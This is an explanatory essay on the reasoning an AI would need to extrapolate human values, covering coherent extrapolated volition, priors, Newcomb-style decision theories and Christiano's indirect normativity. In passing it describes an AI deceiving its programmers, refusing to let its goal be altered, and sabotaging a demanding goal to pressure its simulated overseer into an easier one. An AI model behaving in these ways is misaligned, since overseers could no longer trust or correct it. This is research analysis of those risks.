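# Priors, decision theory and other reasoning an AI needs before it can extrapolate human values

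## What value extrapolation asks of an AI

Value extrapolation means working out what people would want if they knew more, thought longer and reasoned better. It plays a part in AI alignment, the effort to make very capable AI systems act as people would wish, because nobody knows how to write down human values in full. A powerful system that pursued an incomplete list of values could do great harm to achieve what was on the list. Some researchers therefore propose that the system instead estimate what people would want after ideal reflection and act on that estimate.

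To extrapolate human values, an AI must already be able to reason. It needs a prior, the probabilities it assigns to hypotheses before it sees any evidence, and a decision theory, a rule for choosing actions given its beliefs and preferences. It also needs a way to handle uncertainty about facts it could in principle calculate but has not, and about which of several identical observers it is. An error in any of these might lead to an error in its answer about human values.

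### Coherent extrapolated volition

The best-known proposal of this kind comes from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004). His *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* separates a person's decision, which is what she actually picks, from her volition, which is roughly what she would pick if she understood the situation. Arbital's later restatement, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, gives the example of a friend who asks you for the orange juice in the refrigerator. You know that the juice is poisonous, but your friend does not. Your friend would change the request after learning this, so pouring a glass would not be helpful.

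In the juice example, a single fact separates the two. Yudkowsky also imagined Fred, a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers, and asked what Fred's volition would be on the design of a safe AI. Fred would need years of education and would have to answer moral questions that he cannot yet frame. The different people he might become along the way would probably write different designs. Yet some of Fred's wishes are already relevant to the design. He would not want a machine that covered the solar system with paperclips, even though he does not know what a paperclip is.

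Yudkowsky proposed that an AI act on the coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) of humankind, which is what we would want if we "knew more, thought faster", were more like the people we wish we were, and had grown up together. "Thought faster" also covers thinking better. The condition about the people we wish we were addresses desires that a person would disown. For example, Fred may hate Steve and have persuaded himself that killing Steve would protect others. Without the hatred, Fred would look back in horror, so the AI should not count the murder among his wishes.

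The "coherent" in coherent extrapolated volition means that the AI acts only where the extrapolated wishes of many people agree. In Arbital's example, nearly everyone might wish not to become raw material for paperclips, so the AI should prevent that, but it should leave pizza toppings alone if people never agree on them. Strength and clarity count as well as numbers, so a strong, clear wish held by 10% of humanity could offset a weak, muddled preference held by 60%. The AI should also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If people's extrapolated wishes turn out too unpredictable or self-contradictory to interpret, Yudkowsky wanted a young AI to call a programmer or shut down, and never guess.

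Yudkowsky meant coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) as a starting procedure, or "initial dynamic". Its main job is to find out what procedure people would want in its place, after which it may rewrite or replace itself. Arbital warns that CEV is far too difficult a target for anyone's first attempt at a very capable AI, and recommends giving that first system a limited task instead.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the wider strategy indirect normativity. Designers using it give an AI a procedure for finding the right values instead of a list of values. The rationale is that our moral views probably contain serious mistakes, as those of every earlier age did, and that a mind better at reasoning than ours might see past them. Moral philosophers had similar ideas before anyone applied them to machines. According to the page on extrapolated volition at LessWrong, a forum where much of this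 discussion has taken place, the closest are the reflective equilibrium of John Rawls and Nelson Goodman and the ideal advisor theories of John Harsanyi and Peter Railton. In reflective equilibrium, a person adjusts her principles and particular judgments until they fit together. Ideal advisor theories base what is good for a person on what a better-informed version of her would advise.

### The dependence argument

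An AI needs this reasoning machinery because it cannot carry out the reflection that CEV describes. Yudkowsky wrote that, for a single person, this would involve adding new knowledge to her mind, having her think for a year, and looking at her opinions again after fifty years of growing up. The AI would have to do this for everyone alive, with all of them influencing one another. Yudkowsky thought that no amount of computing power would give a perfect simulation of people, because chance quantum events would make the copy diverge from the original. A very detailed simulation might also be a person, which would be a reason not to run it. According to the LessWrong page, we stay uncertain of the result because we cannot run the process.

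The AI must therefore estimate the result of the extrapolation. In Yudkowsky's example, it might be 99% confident that a perfect extrapolation would show between 78% and 82% of people agreeing to some proposition. He hoped to set the problem up so that approximating the answer became "a question of simple fact, to which simple Bayesian intelligence suffices". Bayesian reasoning revises probabilities by a fixed rule as evidence comes in.

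An AI needs several kinds of reasoning before it can extrapolate human values from data. It must start with prior probabilities for the possible answers, because the data alone don't determine whether it should end up 99% confident or 60%. It must be able to assign probabilities to the output of a calculation it hasn't performed. It must also have some view of where it is, because the same texts and camera images would be evidence of something quite different if the AI were a copy running inside someone else's test.

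The AI also needs a decision theory, because it will have to choose actions long before it has a settled estimate of anything. Reading another book, scanning a brain, running one more model of human deliberation and waiting for a programmer are all actions.

The AI also cannot get any of this from the people whose values it is extrapolating, at least not at first. It could ask which prior they would choose for it on ideal reflection, but it would need a prior to estimate their answer. Yudkowsky described the general problem when he wrote that "One cannot bootstrap from a vacuum" and that you cannot ask what definition of "flongy" you would choose if you were flongier. The AI has to start from the person as they are now and work toward their volition. He was writing about definitions of volition and wisdom, but the same order of steps applies to priors and decision theories.

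This dependence argument proves something fairly limited. It does not show that the machinery an AI starts with must be the machinery it ends with. Yudkowsky expected programmers to build a merely satisfactory starting procedure, tinker with it over years and let it make obvious improvements to itself. The argument does not require anyone to write a prior down, either. An AI that picked up its habits of inference in training still favors some hypotheses over others, and still ends up doing one thing and not another. But the first round of extrapolation, whose output would guide all the later repairs, has to run on machinery that no extrapolated human has approved. (Whether the designers could leave these choices to the AI is a separate dispute, which Bostrom's treatment of the subject opened.)

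Arbital defends CEV as something that people with different values could accept in advance, using an analogy of two physicists who disagree about the mass of the electron by a factor of a million. Neither would let the other program his figure into an AI, and neither would accept a figure in between. They might still agree to program in probability theory and a preference for simple hypotheses, and let the AI work out the mass. The analogy takes for granted that nobody will dispute this machinery. That is fair for electrons, because measurements accumulate and any reasonable prior gives way to them. But nobody will ever measure the outcome of fifty years of ideal reflection, so measurements can't correct the AI's prior about it.

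### Priors

Suppose an AI wants to know whether Maria, who eats meat, would give it up after ideal reflection. It then observes that she stopped buying chicken after watching a film about poultry farms. It judges this behavior 80% likely if the hypothesis is true and 20% likely if it is false. The rule for revising the probability is Bayes' law, which Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of the obstacles to a theory of reasoning for agents that are part of the world they reason about, write as

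P(h | e) = P(e | h) × P(h) / P(e)

where h is the hypothesis, e the evidence and P(h) the prior. If the AI began at 50%, its new probability is 0.8 × 0.5 / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5), or 80%. If it began at 1%, the same film and the same chicken take it only to about 4%. Four independent observations of this strength would bring the doubtful AI to 72% and the other to more than 99%, so the two are slowly coming together. An AI that began at exactly zero would stay there whatever Maria did.

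However long a Bayesian reasoner goes on predicting, its total loss exceeds that of any one hypothesis in its prior by at most an amount set by the logarithm of the weight it first gave that hypothesis. Giving a hypothesis a low initial weight therefore adds only a finite loss. Demski and Garrabrant note that this guarantee covers only predictions of what the reasoner will observe. If the truth is not among its hypotheses, its probabilities may oscillate forever, and its estimates of hidden quantities may be bad even while its predictions are good. What Maria would want on reflection is one such hidden quantity. One response is to leave out as few hypotheses as possible. The universal prior does this by giving every program that could produce the data a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, though this brings its own problems.

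### Logical and anthropic uncertainty

Nobody has computed the decimal digit of pi in position 10^100. A sensible person would put the chance that it is a 7 at one in ten, and would pay up to a dollar for a ticket worth ten dollars if it is. Yet the digit is not random. It follows from the definition of pi, so finding it would take more arithmetic, and no experiment would help. Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about facts like this, which follow from what one already knows but which one has not computed.

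Standard probability theory doesn't allow for uncertainty about the digit. As Demski and Garrabrant explain, an ordinary Bayesian reasoner gives probability 1 to every logical truth, so it should already know the digit. Real reasoners don't know every logical truth, and the obvious fix of starting with guesses about mathematics and revising them after each new proof can produce beliefs that swing wildly and never settle.

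The LessWrong page treats what is right for a person as a constant of this kind: the fixed output of a definite procedure applied to her present mind, unknown to her because nobody has run the procedure. On that view, an AI could have a perfect map of Maria's brain and still be unsure of her extrapolated wishes, much as a person can know the definition of pi and not know the digit. Choosing a starting probability is harder for the AI, because ten possible digits suggest one in ten for each, but nobody has a list of the conclusions Maria might reach.

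Anthropic uncertainty is uncertainty about which observer one is among those who would have the same experiences. For example, if a machine scans a sleeping woman, builds nine exact copies of her, and leaves all ten in identical rooms, each will wake with the same memories. There is little dispute about this case, in which each should presumably think there is a one in ten chance that she is the original.

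Now suppose the machine makes no copies if a fair coin lands heads and nine if it lands tails. The woman knows the rules and wakes up in a room. She might reason that somebody with her memories was bound to wake up either way, so she has learned nothing and the probability of tails is still one half. Or she might reason that ten people would be in her position after tails and only one after heads, so the probability of tails is 10/11. Philosophers have argued for decades over a similar case, the Sleeping Beauty problem. More facts about the coin would not settle the argument, because both sides already agree on how the coin behaves.

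### Decision theories and Newcomb's problem

Any serious decision theory gives the same answer for most everyday choices. Philosophers use Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick discussed in a 1969 paper, to show how the theories differ. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives a version in which an agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque. The agent may take box B alone or both boxes. Before the agent chooses, a predictor who has been right 99% of the time puts $1,000,000 in box B if she expects the agent to take only that box, and otherwise leaves it empty.

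| Choice | Box B is full | Box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Causal decision theory ranks actions by what they cause. The agent's choice cannot change what is already in box B. If p is the probability that box B is full, taking only box B is worth p × $1,000,000, and taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more, whatever p is. The causal agent therefore takes both. The predictor is reliable, so she has usually foreseen this choice and left box B empty, and the agent leaves with $1,000.

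Evidential decision theory ranks actions by what they indicate. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) summarises it as "Choose the action with the best news value." In Newcomb's problem, taking only one box is good news because it suggests that the predictor put $1,000,000 in that box. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) calculates the expected value of taking one box as 0.01 × $0 + 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and of taking both as 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. The evidential agent therefore takes one box and usually gets the $1,000,000.

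Defenders of the causal theory reply that one-boxers get more money because the problem rewards irrationality, and that one could as easily invent a predictor who pays people for always choosing the option that comes first in the alphabet. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that Newcomb's predictor responds only to what an agent decides, however it reaches the decision, and anyone can take one box. But they don't side with the evidential theory either. In another standard case, smoking is harmless, and a hidden lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer. On the usual reading of the theory, an evidential agent gives up smoking to avoid evidence that it has the lesion, even though this does not reduce its risk of cancer.

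Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, requires an agent to choose the policy that looked best before it had made any observations, and to keep to it. In the ordinary Newcomb problem a UDT agent takes one box, like the evidential agent. The two agents choose differently if box B is also transparent and the predictor fills it only if she expects the agent, on seeing the million, to leave the $1,000 behind. An evidential agent who can see the million learns nothing further about the box from its own choice, as *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* notes, so it takes both. The predictor expects that and usually leaves box B empty. A UDT agent compares whole policies in advance. Leaving the $1,000 when box B is full, and taking both boxes when it is empty, is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010. Always taking both is worth $11,000.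 The UDT agent therefore chooses the first policy, and leaves the $1,000 even when it can see that box B is full.

UDT depends heavily on the prior. Demski and Garrabrant point out that it makes sense only if the agent's earlier self could foresee every situation that might arise. Also, when the payoff in one situation depends on what the agent would have done in another, a UDT agent keeps weighing the two by the probabilities it originally gave them, so a bad prior would continue to influence its choices however much it had learned since.

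One possible design for CEV that Arbital describes runs into one of these puzzles. The AI extrapolates the wishes of humanity, then extrapolates the wishes of those who contributed to the project, and lets the second extrapolation accept or reject the first. If the extrapolated people knew about this check, they might shape their wishes to pass it, so their expectation of the check would change the result. This kind of influence is acausal, meaning that it works through one agent's prediction or simulation of another, with no signal passing between them. Arbital's remedy is for the AI to delete any worry about the check from the people it extrapolates.

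### Two questions about error

Value extrapolation raises the questions of whether a fault in an AI's reasoning machinery can corrupt the result and, if so, whether that machinery tolerates error better than values do. The second question affects where designers should focus their effort. If a rough prior and a mediocre decision theory tend to improve with use, the hard part is pointing the AI at human wishes. Otherwise, a designer could point it correctly and the extrapolation could still go wrong.

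Mistakes in an AI's values do not seem to correct themselves. An AI that wants only paperclips will get better at making them as it learns more, but it will have no reason to want anything else. Yudkowsky noted that a self-modifying AI with a fixed goal would not let anyone tamper with that goal. Some mistakes in reasoning seem different. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that a causal agent facing Newcomb's problem would gladly commit to taking one box if it could do so before the prediction was made. By its own standards, it has a reason to change how it chooses. This is the beginning of a self-correcting error, meaning one that the agent would notice and want to fix, given time and evidence.

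The AI that gave Maria's change of heart a probability of zero has no such reason, because it will never treat anything she does as a sign of error. Yudkowsky also allowed that different satisfactory starting definitions of volition might lead to different endpoints, each best by its own criterion. This didn't worry him as long as the endpoint was a nice place to live. If priors and decision theories work the same way, an AI could fix every fault it was able to recognize and still reach an endpoint that better priors or a better decision theory would have ruled out.

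## Bostrom's list of design choices and the dispute over delegating them

Bostrom thought an AI would need more than the right goal to behave well. In *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014), he listed four components that any project building a superintelligent AI should be able to explain and justify: goal content, decision theory, epistemology and ratification. Goal content is what the AI pursues. Epistemology covers the AI's prior and its other basic assumptions about the world, including how it handles anthropic uncertainty. Ratification is human review of the AI's plans before it acts on them.

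### What could go wrong with each component

A project that chose CEV as its goal would still have to decide whose wishes to extrapolate. Bostrom considers starting with the adults alive when the project creates the AI and letting their extrapolated wishes decide whether to include anyone else. But if the AI acts only on broad agreement, a stubborn minority of those adults could block protection for animals or digital minds. The project might also reward its own members by giving their wishes extra weight, but then the AI would carry out only an approximation of humanity's wishes.

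Telling the AI to do whatever is morally right would avoid these choices, but it might be much worse for us. Suppose the morally right action is the one that produces the greatest balance of pleasure over suffering. Human brains are not the most efficient way to produce pleasure, so the AI might use our atoms to build something more efficient.

Bostrom is somewhat more hopeful about writing down a decision theory than about writing down values. He still sees a substantial risk of error, because researchers discovered many problems with the popular theories only recently and there may be more to find. The choice of decision theory could determine how an AI responds to extortion by a distant civilization that it merely supposes to exist, or to a tiny chance of an enormous payoff. He thinks a flawed decision theory might lead to an existential catastrophe.

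The designers could instead tell the AI to use whichever decision theory they would have chosen after long thought, which Bostrom calls D. The AI would have to make decisions before it knew what D was, so it would need an interim theory, D′, to guide the search. D′ could be a mixture of the AI's current guesses about D, each weighted by its probability, but nobody knows how to do this in general. For example, causal and evidential decision theory score options differently, so the AI would need a rule for comparing the scores.

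During the search, the AI might also do something irreversible, such as rewriting itself to run on a bad theory forever. Bostrom therefore suggests starting it on a deliberately simple decision theory that ignores exotic considerations, even ones that may be legitimate. The AI would switch to a more sophisticated theory once certain conditions were met. He leaves open whether anyone could make this work.

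An AI whose prior kept it from learning would probably be too incompetent to do much harm. Bostrom worries about a prior that works well almost everywhere but fails on one thing that matters. He compares an AI with such a prior to a quick-witted person who has complete faith in a false dogma. If the AI gave zero probability to an infinite universe, it would reject every theory that implied one, whatever it observed. Many of the priors in the literature give zero probability to a universe that no computer could simulate.

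A prior could also rule out moral facts that don't reduce to facts of any other kind. This would matter for value extrapolation because the AI has to judge what counts as knowing more. The AI could predict that Maria, the meat-eater in the earlier example, would come to believe in such facts, but it would have to treat her belief as a mistake and might correct it before asking what she wanted.

### Human review and a good enough start

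People would need some way to preview the future before they could review a plan for all of it. Bostrom imagines a project that first builds an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, and asks it what would happen if the project ran its CEV code. The oracle could show pictures of the future, report the average, highest and lowest levels of well-being, and tell the life stories of a few people picked at random. If the forecast showed a ruined world, the project could scrap the code and try something else.

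Ratification gives people a chance to catch mistakes in the other three components, but Bostrom sees drawbacks. Rival factions might accept CEV because each expects it to prove them right, and the losers might back out once they saw the result. If people could reject every proposed outcome they disliked, they might also get a future fitted too closely to their present tastes. On balance he favors a preview, with a simple veto that the reviewer can use only a few times before the project shuts down.

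A veto works best against disasters that the reviewer can easily recognize. If the CEV code wrongly concluded that Maria would go on eating meat after ideal reflection, the oracle might show a prosperous world with livestock farms, and a reviewer who ate meat would see no reason to veto it. If the oracle had the same faulty prior as the CEV code, its forecast could also repeat the code's mistakes.

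Bostrom would accept a rough check because he cares more about avoiding catastrophe than about getting every detail right. The reachable universe is so large that people could waste much of it and still have plenty. He also hopes that a superintelligence with sound fundamentals "would gradually repair itself", so the designers would only need to get close enough.

His confidence in this varies by component. He finds it plausible that a wide range of priors would lead a superintelligence to very similar conclusions once it had seen a realistic amount of data. Designers would then only have to avoid a prior so extreme that the AI could never learn certain vital truths. He thinks the risk of an irrecoverable error is larger for decision theory. An AI could change its decision theory at any time, but if the theory was bad enough, it might never see a reason to, or might see it too late, like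 an agent that learns the value of refusing blackmail only after it has received a credible threat. For goals, he hopes that different ways of implementing CEV would lead to the same outcome, or at least to good enough outcomes.

The hope about priors is more justified for cosmology than for extrapolated wishes, which nobody can measure. Bostrom also writes that, after repairing itself, the AI would do as much good as if it had been perfect from the start, but this is true only if it does nothing irreversible before the repair.

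### The case against delegating the research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, has long argued against leaving the theory of reasoning to an AI, even if the AI can repair its own reasoning. Its program on "highly reliable agent designs" studies how an ideal agent would form beliefs and make decisions. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path to Artificial Intelligence Safety*, call the program one of the most controversial and ambitious approaches in AI safety.

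Soares and Fallenstein (2014) set out MIRI's research agenda in *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* and were happy to delegate some research to AI systems. They expected capable systems to make real contributions to computer vision and language processing, because almost any goal gives an AI a reason to see and read better. They also accepted that early smarter-than-human systems could do much of the work of designing safer ones, provided that people could trust the results.

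Part of their argument is that a very capable AI would by default have reasons to deceive its programmers, because most goals are easier to achieve with more resources, including resources that people are using. Nobody could therefore safely ask such an AI how to build an AI that accepts correction.

They also argued that people can't safely delegate a task that they don't understand. Someone who knows probability theory could ask an AI for better and better approximations of Bayesian reasoning. Without probability theory, she could ask only for "good ways to update probabilities", and would have trouble telling whether the AI was answering the right question.

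Soares and Fallenstein considered a proposal very close to Bostrom's D′, in which designers would build an AI that makes good enough decisions, limit it to areas where people trust those decisions, and have it work out how humans would have wanted it to decide. They argued that people did not yet know enough even for this indirect approach. Designers might not need finished theories of decision-making and logical uncertainty, but they would need to understand the obstacles well enough to be confident that the AI would carry out the extrapolation correctly.

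Soares and Fallenstein didn't expect ordinary progress in AI to supply this understanding. They thought standard causal reasoning might be good enough to build a smarter-than-human system despite its flaw, in which case nobody would have to fix the flaw first. The flaw appears in the prisoner's dilemma, where two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. An AI playing against an exact copy of itself should cooperate, because the two will make the same choice. Standard causal reasoning recommends defecting because it holds the copy's choice fixed.

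The worry about deception applies to research on any subject, including medicine. The difficulty of stating the task is more specific to research on how an AI should reason. Engineers can test a vision system on pictures that people have already labeled, but there is no comparable set of correct answers for decision theory. Telling an AI to find the theory that earns the most would favor one side in the dispute over Newcomb's problem, because causal theorists deny that the one-boxers' extra money shows that they chose well.

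The revised agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, keeps both arguments. Soares has not softened his position since then. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?* (2025), an online supplement to a book he wrote with Yudkowsky, says that we probably can't get AI to do our "alignment homework", and that we can't learn by trial and error with superintelligence.

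### Christiano's change from worlds to actions

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed to let ideal reflection decide between decision theories. He had already used a simulated person to define an AI's goal in *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012). In *Indirect decision theory*, he starts from a utility function over possible worlds:

U(w) = how highly Christiano would rate the world w after ideal reflection.

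An AI with this goal would look for the action a that maximizes E[U(w) | do(a)], the expected value of U(w) if it does a. To calculate this, it needs a probability for each possible world and an interpretation of "if it does a". Causal and evidential decision theory interpret that phrase differently, so it seems the designers must choose a prior and a decision theory before they switch the AI on.

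Christiano avoids this by defining a utility function over actions:

U′(a) = how highly Christiano would rate the action a after ideal reflection.

The AI now takes the action with the highest E[U′(a)]. During the reflection, the person works out what makes an action good, including which decision theory and beliefs to use. Until the AI knows the result, it acts on its best estimate of that result.

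For example, suppose an AI faces Newcomb's problem on Maria's behalf and does not know whether she would favor taking one box or both after ideal reflection. If she came to favor one box, she would rate taking one box 9 out of 10 and taking both 2. If she came to favor both, she would rate taking one box 3 and taking both 6. The last two columns of the table give the AI's expected rating for each action, depending on how likely it thinks she is to favor one box.

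| Action | Rating if she favors one box | Rating if she favors both | Expected rating at 70% | Expected rating at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take only box B | 9 | 3 | 7.2 | 4.2 |
| Take both boxes | 2 | 6 | 3.2 | 5.2 |

The choice switches at 30%, so an AI that starts at 70% takes one box and an AI that starts at 20% takes both. Nobody had to give either AI a causal or evidential decision theory, but each needed a prior about Maria's conclusions, which determined its choice.

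The change avoids committing the AI to one philosophical account of such quantities, but Christiano acknowledges that the algorithmic problem of estimating them remains. MIRI's concern that the AI might carry out the extrapolation badly therefore still applies.

The AI also still follows the rule of choosing the action with the highest expected rating. Maria's ratings stop at 10, but Christiano's U′ can be any real number. If her ratings were also unbounded, a small chance that she would give some bizarre action an enormous rating could outweigh everything else.

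Timing may also be a problem, because in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem the AI can see what is in box B before it estimates how Maria would judge its options. Unless reflection had made her an updateless reasoner, she would probably approve of taking both boxes, so the AI would usually find box B empty, as an evidential agent would. In a later interview, Christiano agreed that the dispute over updatelessness is largely semantic, a matter of which questions people find interesting and how they use words like "right". But Maria's use of "right" would still usually determine whether the AI got $1,000 or $1,000,000.

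Christiano considers the objection that the reflecting person would have to understand the consequences of every action. He replies that she need only be as wise as the AI. If an action has a good consequence that is hard to foresee, her approval of it can't affect the AI's choice unless the AI can predict that approval. He adds that the reflection would have to be much wiser than this anyway before anyone should entrust it with the whole future.

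Christiano is less sure that a real AI would work by rating each possible action and taking the best. It might also have to choose what to think about and for how long. Expected utility over worlds might be a useful principle for organizing such a system, because each part could evaluate its work by whether it made good worlds more likely. It is unclear whether ratings of actions could serve the same purpose. Christiano calls this the best reason to study decision theory now, but he finds it weaker and subtler than people often assume, and he is not convinced that an AI couldn't take over that study.

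### An outside assessment

In 2017 Daniel Dewey, who led work on technical AI safety at the funder Open Philanthropy, assessed MIRI's program on the Effective Altruism Forum. He agreed that existing theories of ideal reasoning were unsatisfying and that people should worry about an advanced AI if nobody could explain why it would be safe. But he gave a mature version of MIRI's research only about a 10% chance of significantly helping people build aligned AI.

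Dewey found no case of anyone using a complete formal theory of ideal reasoning to fix or prevent a problem in an actual AI system. Few AI researchers supported the program, including among those Open Philanthropy had asked to review MIRI's papers. He also thought it more promising to train AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. He still wanted funders to support some of MIRI's work, partly because few others would do it.

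Soares replied that early design mistakes can look small but be very hard to undo. His example was the C programming language, whose designers chose in the early 1970s to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length. Decades later, that choice was still a major source of security holes.

Dewey's low estimate concerns whether MIRI's theories would help, so an AI's prior or decision theory could still matter a great deal. He thought learning from people would probably make such theories unnecessary. If he was wrong, he expected the theories most likely to be needed to include a theory of logical uncertainty and a universal prior that other agents could not manipulate.

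## Christiano's 2012 goal defined by a simulated person

Christiano's ratings of actions depend on what a person would conclude after ideal reflection, but they don't specify how she would reflect. He had tried to specify this in his April 2012 essay, *A formalization of indirect normativity*. There he defined an AI's goal by a calculation in which a simulated person, with enormous computing power and as much time as she needs, decides what the AI should value. The calculation is far too long for anyone to carry out, so the AI has to guess the result.

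### How the definition works

The first step is to define a person mathematically. The designers pick someone, say Maria from the earlier examples, and record what she sees and hears and how she responds. The definition then takes the simplest model that is consistent with the recording. If simplicity means the length of a program, and x₁, x₂, … are the recorded inputs and y₁, y₂, … her responses, the model is

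M = the shortest program for which M(xᵢ) = yᵢ for every recorded pair.

The word "shortest" matters because countless programs fit any finite recording. One of them is a table that lists every recorded input with Maria's response and has no output for any other input, so it can't predict how she would respond to something new. But the table gets longer with every hour of recording, while a program that works the way her brain works stays about the same length. After enough hours, that program should be shorter than the table.

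Christiano thought the delicacy of brains made a person easier to specify, even though a small mistake in a simulated brain could produce nonsense. A slightly wrong model would soon mispredict what Maria did, so the recording would rule it out.

The second step puts the model in a hypothetical environment with powerful resources. Maria can think there without hurry, and she might use her computers to create wiser versions of herself or a safe AI to advise her. Christiano proposed this so that people facing a possible catastrophe could concentrate on surviving it and leave the philosophy to someone with more time. He later called this approach "explicit" extrapolation, because it defines what a person would want by what she would do in one favorable setting.

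In the last step, the simulation outputs a single number, U, which the AI tries to make as large as possible. The simulation takes no input, so it has only one possible output, as fixed as a digit of pi. The AI can still affect U, but only if Maria's calculation includes the AI. She might, for example, finish by having her computers simulate the real world, with the AI in it, and score what happens from 0 to 100. U would then be 90 if the AI protects the Amazon rainforest and 20 if it burns the forest down. In that case the AI's choice determines U, though only acausally.

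Christiano did not consider this an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI. He claimed only that, as far as he knew, it was the first precisely specified goal to be "not terrible", meaning that an AI pursuing it without restrictions would not obviously cause a disaster. He also said that nobody would want to run an AI with this goal, but that its precision let people state their objections exactly. Another advantage, which a commenter on *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from Stuart* pointed out, is that the definition assumes less about what morality is than a later proposal does, because Maria can work that out in the simulation.

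### Where the reasoning machinery comes in

The definition needs a prior to pick Maria out of the data. It favors short programs, as the universal prior does, so a program ten bits longer than its rival gets about a thousandth of the weight. Suppose the shortest program that fits the recording copies Maria up to the last recorded second and then does something else. (The malign prior argument, discussed later, gives a reason to expect this.) The AI would pursue whatever that program output. It might understand that the program was not Maria and still have no reason to object, because its goal refers to the program, not to her.

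An error in this prior is therefore an error in the AI's values, and more evidence would not correct it. The AI also has its own prior about the world, which it can revise as it learns.

The AI faces logical uncertainty when it guesses U. Christiano hoped that since people can reason about what someone like Maria would conclude, an AI as smart as people could too, perhaps by noticing that it can watch people or ask them. If the real Maria says she loves forests, this is evidence about the output of a program that resembles her. To use that evidence, the AI has to see the connection between a real person and a mathematically defined program, and Christiano had doubts about whether it would.

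An AI that was unsure of the answer might also do more of the calculation. Suppose it estimates a 60% chance that U favors plan A and a 40% chance that U favors plan B, and that the right plan is worth 100 and the wrong one nothing. Acting on its best guess has an expected value of 60. If it could learn the answer by turning 30% of the matter within reach into computers, and this reduced the right plan's value to 70, it would do better to learn the answer first. One reader of the essay worried that the AI might use up the universe in this way. Maria would presumably hate that, and an AI that guessed so early on would hold back. But it would have to make that guess before doing much of the calculation, using methods for assigning probabilities to uncomputed facts that nobody had worked out in 2012.

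The AI also needs a decision theory to act on its guess. A causal agent could know that U is 90 if it protects the rainforest and 20 if it burns it, yet have no reason to prefer either action, because neither causes a fixed program to output a different number. Christiano had in mind UDT, which lets an agent treat its choice as determining what every simulation of it does. He still thought people should check whether agents using particular versions of UDT could make the inferences his definition required.

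A commenter on *An argument against indirect normativity*, a 2013 follow-up, considered decision theory the likelier point of failure. The simulated researchers could notice any problem with the definition that people can notice now. But if the AI outside the simulation had the wrong decision theory, it might lose a bargaining game with another agent and in effect abandon its goal. Maria could work out the correct decision theory in the simulation and it would not help, because an AI that had given up on her conclusions would no longer be trying to guess them. (The follow-up's own argument, which Christiano agreed was serious, concerns blackmail.)

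### The AI's view of its own world

In the discussion after the essay, Christiano himself raised the worry about simulation. To learn anything about U from the physical world, the AI must assume something about where its observations come from. Christiano considered the assumption that its environment is drawn from the universal prior. The AI seems to need a similar assumption even to work out how to build things, but he was not sure it would make this assumption when its goal was such a complicated piece of mathematics.

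If it did make the assumption, it might conclude that it was living in a simulation. Some of the short programs that the universal prior favors might describe a universe whose inhabitants simulate the AI and choose what it sees. Those inhabitants could have perverse motives. When the AI saw Maria say that she loved forests, it would take this as something the simulators wanted it to see, and it might draw a very different conclusion about U.

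Christiano expected a proper formulation of UDT to avoid both problems, and added that if it didn't, people would have to solve them anyway. The second point is fair, since any AI with such a prior might doubt its surroundings. But his definition makes the doubt harder to resolve, because nobody can measure U.

### Asking the simulated person for a prior

One reader suggested that the AI ask the simulated person which universal prior to use. He conceded that such an AI probably wouldn't work straight away, but thought it might be able to bootstrap, using a rough prior to find a better one.

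The dependence argument implies that the AI must guess Maria's answer using the prior it already has. Suppose one AI starts with prior A, looks at the evidence about Maria, and concludes that she would recommend prior B. It switches to B, reaches the same conclusion, and stops. A second AI starts with prior C, interprets the same evidence differently, concludes that she would recommend C, and also stops. The simulation can recommend only one prior, so at least one AI is wrong, even though both tried to answer the right question and followed their best guess.

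Another participant agreed that the AI could ask, but pointed out that nobody knew what the prior should assign probabilities to, or whether probabilities were the right tool. The AI would still need some starting principles, which had to "allow fundamental correction" as the research in the simulation progressed and be good enough for that correction to happen.

This is a weaker demand than getting the prior right, and designers can aim for it. The second AI's prior would pass if further evidence about Maria could eventually persuade the AI that she would recommend B, but not if the AI would explain away everything she did. The condition also rules out any starting principle that stops the AI from replacing probabilities with something better. This part is harder to check because nobody knows what the replacement would be.

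### The AI's influence over the simulated person

A reader also objected that the AI might use acausal influence to get an easy goal. The AI's goal is to make U large, and Maria decides how to calculate U. If she tries to predict what the AI would do with each goal she might give it, the AI's policy can affect her decision. The reader came to think this was a strong argument against indirect normativity in general.

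For example, suppose Maria is choosing between a demanding goal, on which an AI that worked hard would score 70, and an easy goal, which gives the AI 100 just for keeping people alive. The AI could adopt the policy of working properly on the easy goal but sabotaging the demanding one, where it would then score only 5. If Maria foresees this, she might settle for the easy goal. If she gives in with probability p, the AI's expected score under this policy is 100p + 5(1 − p), which is more than 70 when p is above about 68%.

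Another participant replied that the AI can't control a program that takes no input from it, so the simulation should run without such input and output its result blindly. He compared this to the usual problem of keeping an AI in a box, but in reverse. He saw no additional problem in the possibility that the simulated people might run a copy of the outside AI, because they should avoid that for the same reason they should avoid running any other dangerous AI.

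Taking no input is easy to guarantee, because the designers can leave input out of the definition. But Maria has powerful computers and knows why she is there, so she can think about the AI without receiving anything from it. The second rule therefore depends on her self-control, and she would eventually have to break the rule. Christiano answered that once the people in the simulation were powerful enough, they would let the AI in, because this is how they control it. In the rainforest example, U depends on what the AI does only because Maria's computers simulate the AI.

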